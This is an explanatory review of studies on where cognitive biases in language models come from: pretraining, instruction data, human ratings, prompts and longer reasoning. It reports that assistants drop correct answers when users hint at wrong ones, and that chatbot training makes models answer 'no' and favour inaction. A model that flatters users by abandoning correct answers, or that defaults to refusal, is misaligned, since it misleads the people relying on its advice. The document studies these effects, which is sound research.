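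Teo would accept an unprompted error as evidence against the account only if it resembled human error in four ways. It would have to vary with the situation, lean in the direction a theory of human bias predicts, depend on earlier choices in repeated play, and stay stable when the wording changes. Nobody has applied all four tests to the gift questions. The fourth would be awkward to apply because a framing effect is itself a response to wording.

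Retrieval alone doesn't explain why models would give the consistent answer, since papers about the gift questions also report the inconsistent choices most people make. Teo's account needs another reason to expect models to retrieve the rule rather than those choices.

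## Which stage of training the errors come from

When a finished model makes a human-like error, its answer doesn't show whether the error came from pretraining, from example replies or from human ratings. Comparing models of different sizes or ages doesn't settle this either, because developers usually change several things at once. A better method is to change one part of training, keep the rest the same and measure the errors again.

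### Before and after instruction tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared pretrained models with versions that had also gone through instruction tuning. One of the biases they measured was the certainty effect, which this pair of choices brings out:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Both options risky | 20% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 |
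| One option certain | 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for certain |

People tend to choose A in the first row and B in the second, which no utility function can explain. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, A is better in the second row when 0.8u(4,000) is greater than u(3,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.2u(4,000) and 0.25u(3,000), which is the comparison in the first row. A consistent person therefore chooses A both times or B both times. The bias score is the share of answers that choose B when it is certain, minus the share that choose B when it is risky.

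The researchers also measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. They scored it by how much more often a model correctly rejected invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable than when it was about made-up things.

| Model | Training | Certainty effect | Belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | Pretraining only | 0.00 | 0.04 |
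| DaVinci-002 | Instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instruction tuning and human ratings | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| T5 | Pretraining only | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | Pretraining only | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.31 |

All the scores rose after instruction tuning, although the rise in T5's certainty effect could be due to chance. Results were more mixed for the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes people switch between two others.

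A pretrained model may score near zero because it lacks the bias or because it isn't responding to the question, so a higher score after instruction tuning doesn't prove that the tuning introduced the bias. In the decoy test, GPT-3 DaVinci almost always chose the last option. When Itzhak and colleagues showed the pretrained Mistral a few unrelated questions with answers, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the instruction-tuned version's. Mistral seems to have had the bias already, and the examples seem only to have prompted it to answer. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low, so this explanation may not apply to them.

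Research on a related error supports the same conclusion. Many assistants abandon a correct answer if the user hints at a wrong one, for example by writing "I think the answer is B". *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that, on questions where the model knew the answer, the rate of such reversals rose from 5.3% after pretraining to 57.7% after training on example replies.

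In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found that most pretrained models follow hints when the prompt is plain text instead of a chat. Training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples made a pretrained model follow hints in chats too. None of those examples contained a hint, so post-training can bring out an error that its examples don't demonstrate. Much of the effect came from the same few components of the network before and after this training. A later stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect in almost every comparison.

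### Swapping the instruction data

Three of the four researchers behind *Instructed to Bias* then ran a more direct test. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instruction data. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and assistants, and Flan consists of single questions and answers from more than a thousand language tasks. OLMo's developers had used Tulu-2 and T5's had used Flan, but the researchers trained each model on both sets.

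Training each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which set things like the order of the training examples, produced twelve new models. If instruction data causes the biases, models trained on the same instruction data, such as Tulu-2, should show similar biases. If pretraining causes them, models that share a pretrained model, such as OLMo, should be the ones with similar biases.

The tests covered 32 biases. Thirty of them came from a collection of workplace decisions with 1,000 test cases per bias. In a test of anchoring, a manager decides what percentage of the testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. One version of the prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If the model answers 40% without that question and 50% with it, its score is (50 − 40)/50 = 0.2. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the model's answer moved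 in the opposite direction from the expected bias.

The average scores for four of the biases show both possible patterns:

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

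The framing effect depended almost entirely on the pretrained model. Loss aversion varied with the instruction data, and all six models trained on Tulu-2 scored higher on it than any of the six trained on Flan. One such pattern among 32 biases could be a coincidence.

To compare all the biases at once, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a list of coordinates, which they call a bias vector. Two models with similar biases are then close together. For each model, let a be its average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from those in the other group. The silhouette score is the average, over all models, of

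(b − a) / max(a, b)

This measure of clustering is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when models in the same group are no more alike than models in different groups. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Only the pretraining result was higher than chance would usually produce. With separate scores for individual scenarios instead of one average per bias, both groupings beat chance, but pretraining still scored higher (0.066 against 0.034).

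Pretraining therefore mattered more, but 0.104 is a low score. On average, two models with the same pretraining were only about 11% closer together than two with different pretraining, and the figure for instruction data was about 4%. Much of the remaining variation came from the random seeds. The three copies of OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, so a researcher who tested only one of them could have reported a strong bias in either direction.

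The training method may also have exaggerated the influence of pretraining. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. But they found the same pattern in six models that other developers had trained in full, starting from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

A bigger limitation is that nobody changed the pretraining text. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as text, and any of these could explain why their biases differ. The study therefore doesn't show that the models learned human bias from human writing. Some of the differences are hard to explain that way, since people don't have the reversed belief bias found in OLMo. To test inheritance directly, researchers would have to pretrain the same model twice, with and without a particular error in the text. Krestnikov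 did this with mathematical errors in small models, but it would be expensive with large ones.

The result is also compatible with the earlier finding from *Instructed to Bias*. Suppose any instruction tuning raises every model's scores by 0.2. All the bias vectors then move by the same amount in the same direction, so the distances between them don't change. The silhouette score depends only on those distances, so it would not detect a bias that instruction tuning adds equally to all models.

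### Saying no and doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) traces two biases to the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. One is omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, which people also have. The other is a tendency to answer "no", which changes the advice when someone rewords the question. For example, a chatbot with this bias tends to answer "no" whether someone asks if they should leave a meeting to help a roommate or if they should stay.

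According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Swapping "yes" and "no" shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

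To find the source of the biases, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version showed both biases strongly, while the pretrained version and Centaur showed neither. Centaur is a pretrained Llama that other researchers had trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments.

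Including Centaur makes this comparison better than a simple before-and-after test. A pretrained model might seem unbiased only because it doesn't answer questions properly, but Centaur had learned to answer them and still lacked the biases. So further training doesn't always produce the biases, but something about chatbot training probably does. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and it doesn't separate the effect of training on example replies from that of training on human ratings. Cheung and colleagues describe the comparison as "some evidence".

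The tendency to say "no" is hard to count as an inherited error, because people hardly show it. Chatbot training may teach caution, since a reply that advises against something is less likely to cause trouble for the developer. That could strengthen both biases even if no rater shares them.

### How raters' biases could get in

Human ratings offer a direct route for human error. In RLHF, people usually compare two replies to the same prompt, and a separate program called a reward model learns to give each reply a score, r, that accounts for their choices. The standard formula for the probability that a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2 is

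P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0, people choose at random, and as β increases, they choose the reply with the higher reward more reliably. If the rewards differ by 1, people choose the better reply 73% of the time when β is 1 and 52% when β is 0.1.

This formula treats human mistakes as noise. Suppose three out of four raters prefer a reply saying that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. With β = 1, the formula matches that 75% if the wrong reply's reward is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the correct one's. If we assume raters are less reliable and set β to 0.1, the gap has to be 11. The wrong reply gets the higher reward for any positive β.

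The next step makes the errors worse, because reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whichever reply has the highest reward. This works like a vote among the raters, much as a temperature of 0 works like a vote among writers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 29 biases and Mistral 7B, using training data in which the biased answer won three out of four comparisons. Training with a fixed β reduced the model's share of unbiased answers from 42.4% to about 1.7%.

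Their remedy, which they proposed in May 2026, is to give each comparison its own β. Another language model estimates the probability, D, that the rater's choice reflects a bias, and then

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k determines how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with D = 0.1 has a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 has a β of 0.02. When training starts with equal rewards, each comparison pushes them apart with a force proportional to its β. Three suspicious choices then push with a combined force of about 0.05, and a single trusted one pushes the other way with 0.98, so the minority wins.

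With this change, the trained model gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time on the same data. The improvement depended on how well the judging model could identify each bias. Scores rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it could identify with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four where its accuracy was close to chance. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, because it sometimes had the direction backwards.

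Horter and colleagues used simulated raters and chose how often those raters would be biased, so their experiment shows that biased ratings can ruin a model's answers, but not that this happens in practice. Real raters spend most of their time comparing ordinary replies, few of which involve gambles or probabilities. The remedy also raises the question of what counts as a bias. The researchers acknowledge that letting a model overrule what people say they prefer risks being paternalistic. This is a bigger problem for loss aversion than for the Linda question.

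A bias that appears after RLHF may come from the reward model's own pretraining as well as from the raters, because a reward model usually starts out as a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Gemma and Llama differed in how they ranked words about agency and communion (roughly, individual achievement and connection with others). Training both on the same human preferences narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In some reward models, a clear gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons.

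### Do ratings make preferences more human?

Bini and colleagues conjecture that human ratings make answers to preference questions more human-like, but they did not test this, because they compared finished models and never varied the ratings.

The certainty effect rose from 0.24 in DaVinci-002 to 0.67 in DaVinci-003, which fits the conjecture, since OpenAI added training on human ratings between the two. But OpenAI didn't publish everything that changed. Models also seemed to pick up loss aversion from the example replies in Tulu-2, so such replies might have a similar effect without any ratings.

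A much larger study suggests the opposite. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with a total of 208,021 participants and measured the probability each model gave to what each person did next. Pretrained models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they are growing. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models widened from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

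This is compatible with the finding that instruction tuning strengthens human biases, because a model can get worse at predicting people by exaggerating what they do. Suppose that 60% of people make an error. A model that gives the error a probability of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.67, and one that gives it 0.5 has a penalty of 0.69. A model that gives it 0.99 has a much larger penalty, 1.85, even though it is right about the most common answer. DaVinci-003's certainty effect and the chatbots' omission bias could be exaggerations of this kind.

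Exaggeration isn't the whole explanation. If post-training had only made models too sure of the popular answer, their best guess would still be right as often as before, but Binz and colleagues found that it was right less often. Reasoning experiments showed some of the largest drops. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers overwrites human mistakes that the pretrained model had learned. Bini and colleagues could still be right about preference questions, which have no correct answer to train for. Testing this would require training the same model with different amounts of human ratings and giving each version the same preference questions.

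Post-training can also make models more human-like when that is the goal. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the pretrained model it was built from, even in experiments unlike those it was trained on.

### Human-like values from correct sums

All these explanations assume that human opinions enter the model at some stage of training. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) tested a small model, Arithmetic-GPT, trained without them. Its training data contained no ordinary text, only a million equations like "0.5\*100=+50", the kind of calculation someone would do to find the average payoff of a gamble.

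In one version of the training data, all amounts and probabilities were equally common. In the other they were as common as in real life, where small payments greatly outnumber large ones and people describe things as nearly certain or nearly impossible more often than as even chances. The researchers then used the models' internal activity to predict a large set of human choices between gambles. The table shows how much of the variation in those choices each method explained:

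| Method | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 70.8% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, evenly spread numbers | 69.3% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 21.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, internal activity | 66.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, its own choices | 14.2% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% |
| Difference in average payoff | 31.6% |

The 70.8% comes from a statistical model fitted to the human choices, with hundreds of numbers from inside Arithmetic-GPT as inputs. Arithmetic-GPT itself doesn't choose between gambles. The result is less surprising given that human data was used in the fitting. In the two rows for Llama 3, its internal activity explained 66.2% of the variation, but its own choices explained only 14.2%. A language model can therefore contain information that helps predict people's choices without tending to choose as they do.

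Another result doesn't depend on human choices. Zhu and colleagues measured how far apart Arithmetic-GPT's internal activity placed different amounts of money. With realistic numbers, the spacing followed prospect theory's value function, with exponents of 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses and a loss aversion of 1.4. An agent with these values would reverse its choice on the gift questions, as most people do, without having read about anyone's choices.

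All the sums in this training data were correct, so the distortion didn't come from copying mistakes. A plausible cause is that the model learned to distinguish common small amounts better than rare large ones, since the spacing was less human-like when all amounts were equally common. If larger models acquire biases this way, removing biased opinions from their training text won't help, because the bias comes from how often different numbers appear. Models would still, in a sense, inherit the bias from people, but through how people spend money and talk about chance rather than through their errors.

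There isn't yet much reason to think larger models acquire their biases this way. Arithmetic-GPT has only about 10 million parameters, and Llama 3's internal activity showed fewer of these human-like distortions. But the experiment shows that a human-like pattern in a model isn't proof that the model learned it from human judgements.

### Rewards that no person has to judge

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that human data limits what AI can achieve, because new theorems and inventions are not in existing text. Human ratings also limit a model, because it gets no credit for a good idea that its raters fail to recognise. Silver and Sutton warn that a system trained to imitate human thought may inherit the mistaken assumptions in that thought. They propose that AI should learn mainly from the results of its own actions.

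In training on checkable answers, the model tries a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Suppose that only 1% of writers solve a type of problem, so a perfect imitator at temperature 1 solves it 1% of the time. Training with a checker can raise the odds of success no matter how rare the right answer was among writers. If each round doubles the odds, they rise from 1 to 99 to better than even in seven rounds. Pretraining still matters because the model has to succeed at least occasionally at the start.

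Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. It started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more, using a proof checker to identify the valid ones.

Recent results in mathematics support their claim about ability. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* One solution is an efficient algorithm for linear programming whose number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other is a disproof, verified with the proof checker Lean, of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the length of paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes. No one had written these solutions down before, so the AI can't have copied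 them. But the results don't show how much rewards for checkable answers contributed, since a model might also find such solutions by combining ideas from different writers.

They also provide little evidence about bias. Brilliant mathematicians can be loss averse, and a proof checker doesn't test for that. Training on checkable answers corrects the errors that cause wrong answers to the training problems. It could plausibly reduce mistakes on probability problems about hospitals and urns, because a program can verify the answers. The choice between a sure 500 and an even chance of 1,000 has no correct answer to verify, so whatever preference the model learned in earlier training may remain.

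Developers could reward consistency instead. A program can check whether a model's answers to the two gift questions match without deciding which answer is right. But a model could earn that reward by always choosing option B, and a consistently reckless model would earn as much as a consistently cautious one. People would still have to decide how much risk the model should accept.

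## How prompts and longer reasoning change the errors

The same trained model can make an error after one prompt and avoid it after another. Researchers can study what changes its answers by keeping the model fixed and varying the prompt or how long the model reasons before answering.

### Copying other people's choices

In August 2026, Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. They added that people still preferred one of them, for example by taking 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. Each model then chose between a sure amount of one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. Both lottery prizes are worth the same, so the currency of the sure amount shouldn't matter.

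The currency affected the models' choices. When the sure amount was 10, the models followed people's preference in 37.5% of runs, taking the sure amount in the popular currency but not in the other, which cost them nothing. When the sure amount was only 5, they still did this in 17% of runs, giving up half the money.

In a second experiment, the prompt described people who had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone who thinks the currencies are equal would make the same choice, so these choices don't imply a preference for Tenits. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o always inferred in its explanations that people preferred them. The prompt may partly explain this, because it began with a statement that people treat the currencies differently and then gave four examples in which they chose the same one. Human readers might well draw the same conclusion, but Yechiam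 and Tarabeih didn't test any.

Their third experiment was about loss aversion. The prompt described six even bets, each with a gain of $6 and a loss of between $2 and $7, and reported how many participants in an invented study had accepted each one. The models then decided whether to accept the same bets. The table gives λ, the weight on losses relative to gains, for the models and for someone who always sided with the reported majority (and accepted the one bet on which people were evenly split):

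| Reported choices | Participants | Majority | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averse | 10,583 | 1.75 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Loss averse | 43 | 1.75 | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Gain seeking | 10,583 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Gain seeking | 43 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.93 |

Qwen's figures are almost exactly what it would get by repeating the majority's answers, while GPT-4o moved only part of the way toward those answers. Whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583 made little difference to either model's responses.

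Yechiam and Tarabeih see this as a failure of statistical reasoning, since 43 people may not represent the population. That is fair for some of the bets. If people in general were evenly split on a bet, at least 60% of a group of 43 would refuse it about one time in nine, but at least 75% would refuse it only about one time in 3,300. The prompt included figures of both sizes. The copying is a bigger problem than the indifference to sample size, because when a model is asked for its own decision, there is little reason for it to adopt strangers' attitudes to risk, however many strangers there are.

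GPT-4o copied less when it answered all six bets together. The reported choices then affected its answer only on the bet with an equal gain and loss, where accepting and refusing have the same average payoff.

### Reading research on loss aversion

Yechiam and Tarabeih next gave the models real abstracts from three analyses that disagree about how loss averse people are. With no paper, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09. Its λ was 1.79 after it read the abstract of the analysis that reports an average of 1.96, and 1.04 after the one that reports 1.07. The full papers had a weaker effect, with λ at 1.52 and 1.08 respectively. The paper reporting strong loss aversion treats loss aversion as a disproportionate reaction to losses, yet reading the paper made the model more loss averse.

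The prompt itself may explain this result, because it included an instruction to answer "using \*only\* the information provided below". An abstract about how people treat losses contains no argument for accepting or refusing a particular bet, so a model that followed the instruction could reasonably answer as those people would. The condition with no paper also lacked this instruction, so the rise from 1.09 to 1.79 could come from the instruction as well as the abstract.

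All the abstracts came with the same instruction, so comparing them with one another avoids the second problem. The gap between 1.79 and 1.04 shows that the abstracts' content mattered, but it might not have mattered without the instruction. The three earlier experiments are better evidence that models copy without being told to, because they didn't restrict the models to the information provided.

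Qwen's λ was 1.17 after the abstract reporting strong loss aversion and 1.05 after the one reporting almost none, a much smaller difference than GPT-4o's. Yet when the prompt listed people's decisions on the same bets, Qwen had copied them more than GPT-4o did. Qwen may have been copying answers then, rather than adopting an attitude to losses. An abstract gives an average λ, and the model has to work out what that implies for each bet.

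Both models are from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The papers were in the prompt rather than the training text, so the results matter most for assistants that look up research before giving advice.

### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues first tried to correct errors with a single sentence telling each of their twelve models to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility theory. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. Telling the models to act as real-world retail investors lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions and had no clear effect on answers to belief questions. These changes are small, given that some models made the human error every time they were asked a particular question.

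The researchers then tested two longer prompts on three of the preference questions, including the one about gifts. Both prompts kept the sentence about being a rational investor, and the researchers compared the results with those from that sentence alone. One prompt added a written procedure for calculating each option's expected utility. Rational answers fell by about 10 points, which could be due to chance. The other prompt added a summary of prospect theory and told the models to avoid the mistakes it describes. Rational answers fell by about 29 points, and human-like answers rose by about 20.

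The experiment may not have tested the procedure fairly. Models had to state their choice first and then explain it in fewer than 50 words, so any calculation they wrote came too late to affect the choice. The marking was also a problem, because the procedure called for a cautious utility function. A cautious investor may turn down an even bet to win $110 or lose $100, but Bini and colleagues counted turning it down as the human error.

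Bini and colleagues suggest that the summary of prospect theory made answers worse because too much information hinders models. It seems at least as likely that the models copied the summary, which stated that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. That is the human-like answer to the gift questions. Copying may also explain why one model began to rely on the p-value threshold after McShane and colleagues added a warning about such thresholds. Testing an equally long passage on an unrelated subject would help to separate the two explanations, but Bini and colleagues didn't try this.

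### Reading more about the options

Most tests of framing give a model a few sentences and ask for a choice. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) let models read more before choosing. In one of its four scenarios, a disease threatens 600 people. A safe programme saves 200 of them for certain, and a risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Another version describes the same safe programme as one in which 400 people will die for certain.

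Before choosing, a model could read up to two, three or four of seven cards about the options, on subjects such as cost, timing and the worst case. In a further condition it got no cards. The table gives the framing gap, which is the percentage of safe choices with gain wording minus the percentage with loss wording:

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
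| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, all six models often made the usual human error. The cards usually shrank the gap, but GPT-4o mini's gap grew.

The cards could have narrowed the gap between the gain and loss wordings without making the models less sensitive to framing. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, and with a limit of three or four cards the models nearly always read the one about the worst case. The models already chose the safe option at least 83% of the time with the gain wording, so any push towards safety had much more room to change their answers to the loss wording and would narrow the gap. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge this, and also that the cards described outcomes both as gains and as losses.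 A fairer test would use cards that favour neither option.

The exact wording also mattered. When the researchers paraphrased the original scenarios without changing the numbers or the frame, the gap with no cards varied by between 7 and 50 points, depending on the model.

### Thinking for longer

Psychologists often attribute biases to quick, intuitive thinking, which slower thinking can correct. If a model's written reasoning works like slow thinking, its biases should shrink as it reasons for longer. Kraishan tested this prediction in October 2026 in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*.

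The test used 30 short scenarios about managers' decisions, five for each of six biases. The biases were anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project because of what one has already put in), confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits one's beliefs) and the availability heuristic (judging events as likelier when examples come easily to mind). Seven models from four families answered each version of each scenario ten times at each setting, a total of 12,350 calls.

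Every scenario had a neutral version and one with a manipulation, such as an irrelevant number. The models answered on a scale of n options, and Kraishan calculated a signed score:

s = k × (average answer with the manipulation − average answer without it) / (n − 1)

The value of k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model moved in the direction expected of people. If a manipulation moves the average answer on an 11-point scale from option 5 to option 7, the score is 0.2 if people would also move up and −0.2 if they would move down. The absolute value of the score is the size of the bias.

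Kraishan set reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but raising the limit didn't make every model reason longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote an average of 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three higher limits, while GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 at each. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit, and Kraishan couldn't turn their reasoning off. Kraishan therefore measured reasoning by the number of tokens each model actually wrote.

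Reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias. On average, the reasoning models' scores were 0.031 larger in magnitude than those of the matching models without reasoning (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074, p = 0.157). Typical scores were between 0.24 and 0.30, so the interval is consistent with at most a very small benefit on these scenarios. No model's bias reliably shrank as it wrote more.

However, the experiment can't show what much longer reasoning would do. Claude was the only model whose reasoning the limits clearly controlled, and its reasoning averaged no more than 620 tokens, about a page of text.

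### Biases that run backwards

The direction of the biases was more surprising. This table gives the average signed scores, with p-values adjusted for testing six biases:

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 | 0.037 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 | 0.256 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | 0.197 |
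| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | 0.227 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | 0.010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 | 0.256 |

Only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans, and it did so in all seven models. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment went in the opposite direction in all seven, but five scenarios were enough to make the result reliable only for framing. Kraishan suggests that post-training may have made models overcorrect for human errors.

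The scenarios could also be responsible. All seven models answered the same 30, so a quirk in the wording or scoring of a few could make every model's biases look reversed. Kraishan did not test whether people show the expected biases on these scenarios. The framing result also conflicts with Chandramouli and Gernand, who found large framing effects in the human direction in all six of their models. Both studies included a Qwen3 model, which suggests that the questions account for at least part of the difference.

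Loss aversion raises a different problem. Kraishan points out that a model that maximised its average payoff would score below zero on these questions. If so, zero isn't the rational score, and a model that reasons its way to the better bet looks more biased. This could distort the main comparison, because loss aversion accounted for a sixth of the scenarios but about a third of the total bias. It might also explain why the signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 moved slightly further from the human direction when the models reasoned more.

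Anchoring gives a cleaner test, since an irrelevant number shouldn't move the answer either way. There, too, longer reasoning had no reliable effect.

### Repeating the anchor

Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios that tested for it and in five of the seven models. The average reduction was 0.015, about a tenth of the original effect (p = 0.057).

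Five scenarios are too few for that p-value to be evidence of no effect. Treating it as such evidence is the mistake McShane and colleagues found in models and researchers. Even if the instruction did nothing, all five results would point the same way 6.25% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵), so a test that counted only directions could never give a p-value below 0.05. The instruction probably helps a little, but about nine-tenths of the anchoring remained. With so few scenarios, Kraishan could also have missed an equally small benefit from reasoning.

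A bargaining study found larger reductions. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models haggle over 161 products from online classified adverts. In some negotiations, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. This raised the price Qwen2.5 paid by about 29% of the gap between the buyer's and seller's targets. For QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, the increase was about 18%. When the researchers warned the buyer about the tactic, the increases fell to about 14% for Qwen2.5 and zero for QwQ.

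Without a warning, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 resisted the high opening price no better than GPT-4o, but it did better with one. Reasoning may therefore help most when the prompt identifies what to guard against. These results aren't directly comparable with Kraishan's, because a seller's opening price may indicate what the seller will accept, so moving somewhat toward it isn't necessarily an error.

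### Problems that a model can calculate

The strongest evidence in favour of reasoning models comes from gambles. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at between 0.86 and 1 with those of an agent that always takes the higher average payoff, compared with below 0.5 for the leading models without reasoning. The reasoning models also hardly changed their choices when the researchers reordered the options or reworded gains as losses.

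This is compatible with Kraishan's result on anchoring. When a prompt states every payoff and probability, a model can calculate which gamble pays more on average and get the same answer under either wording. A manager's estimate of how much equipment to set aside can't be calculated this way, so more reasoning may just produce more text that the anchor still influences.

The models' advantage shrank when they had to estimate the odds from a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of being given the odds. All the leading models then chose the option with the highest average payoff less often, and their choices became more like people's. The reasoning models changed less than the others.

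Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in both their training and how long they reason, and the paper suggests that training in mathematics is the main cause of the gap between them. Asking a model to explain itself helped less. Asking for a one-sentence reason moved most models closer to the highest average payoff, but asking for a mathematical justification often moved them further away again.

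In other experiments, reasoning made errors worse. Buchanan and Foster tried to reduce four small models' tendency to favour option A or option B by asking them to explain their reasoning before choosing between two portfolios. In three of the models, the tendency became about three times as strong or more, and Qwen 3 8B switched to favouring the other option. Sun and colleagues found that reasoning didn't reduce the effect of shopping cues in any of four Qwen 3 models and increased it in two. Reasoning also led Qwen3-14B to form price bubbles in the forecasting market.

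A model's confidence in its first answer may affect anchoring more than the length of its reasoning does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that models can resist an anchor when they are confident, even if they are wrong, while unsure models give way to it even if they are usually accurate. If that is right, reasoning should reduce anchoring when it leads the model to a confident answer, and do little when the model remains unsure.
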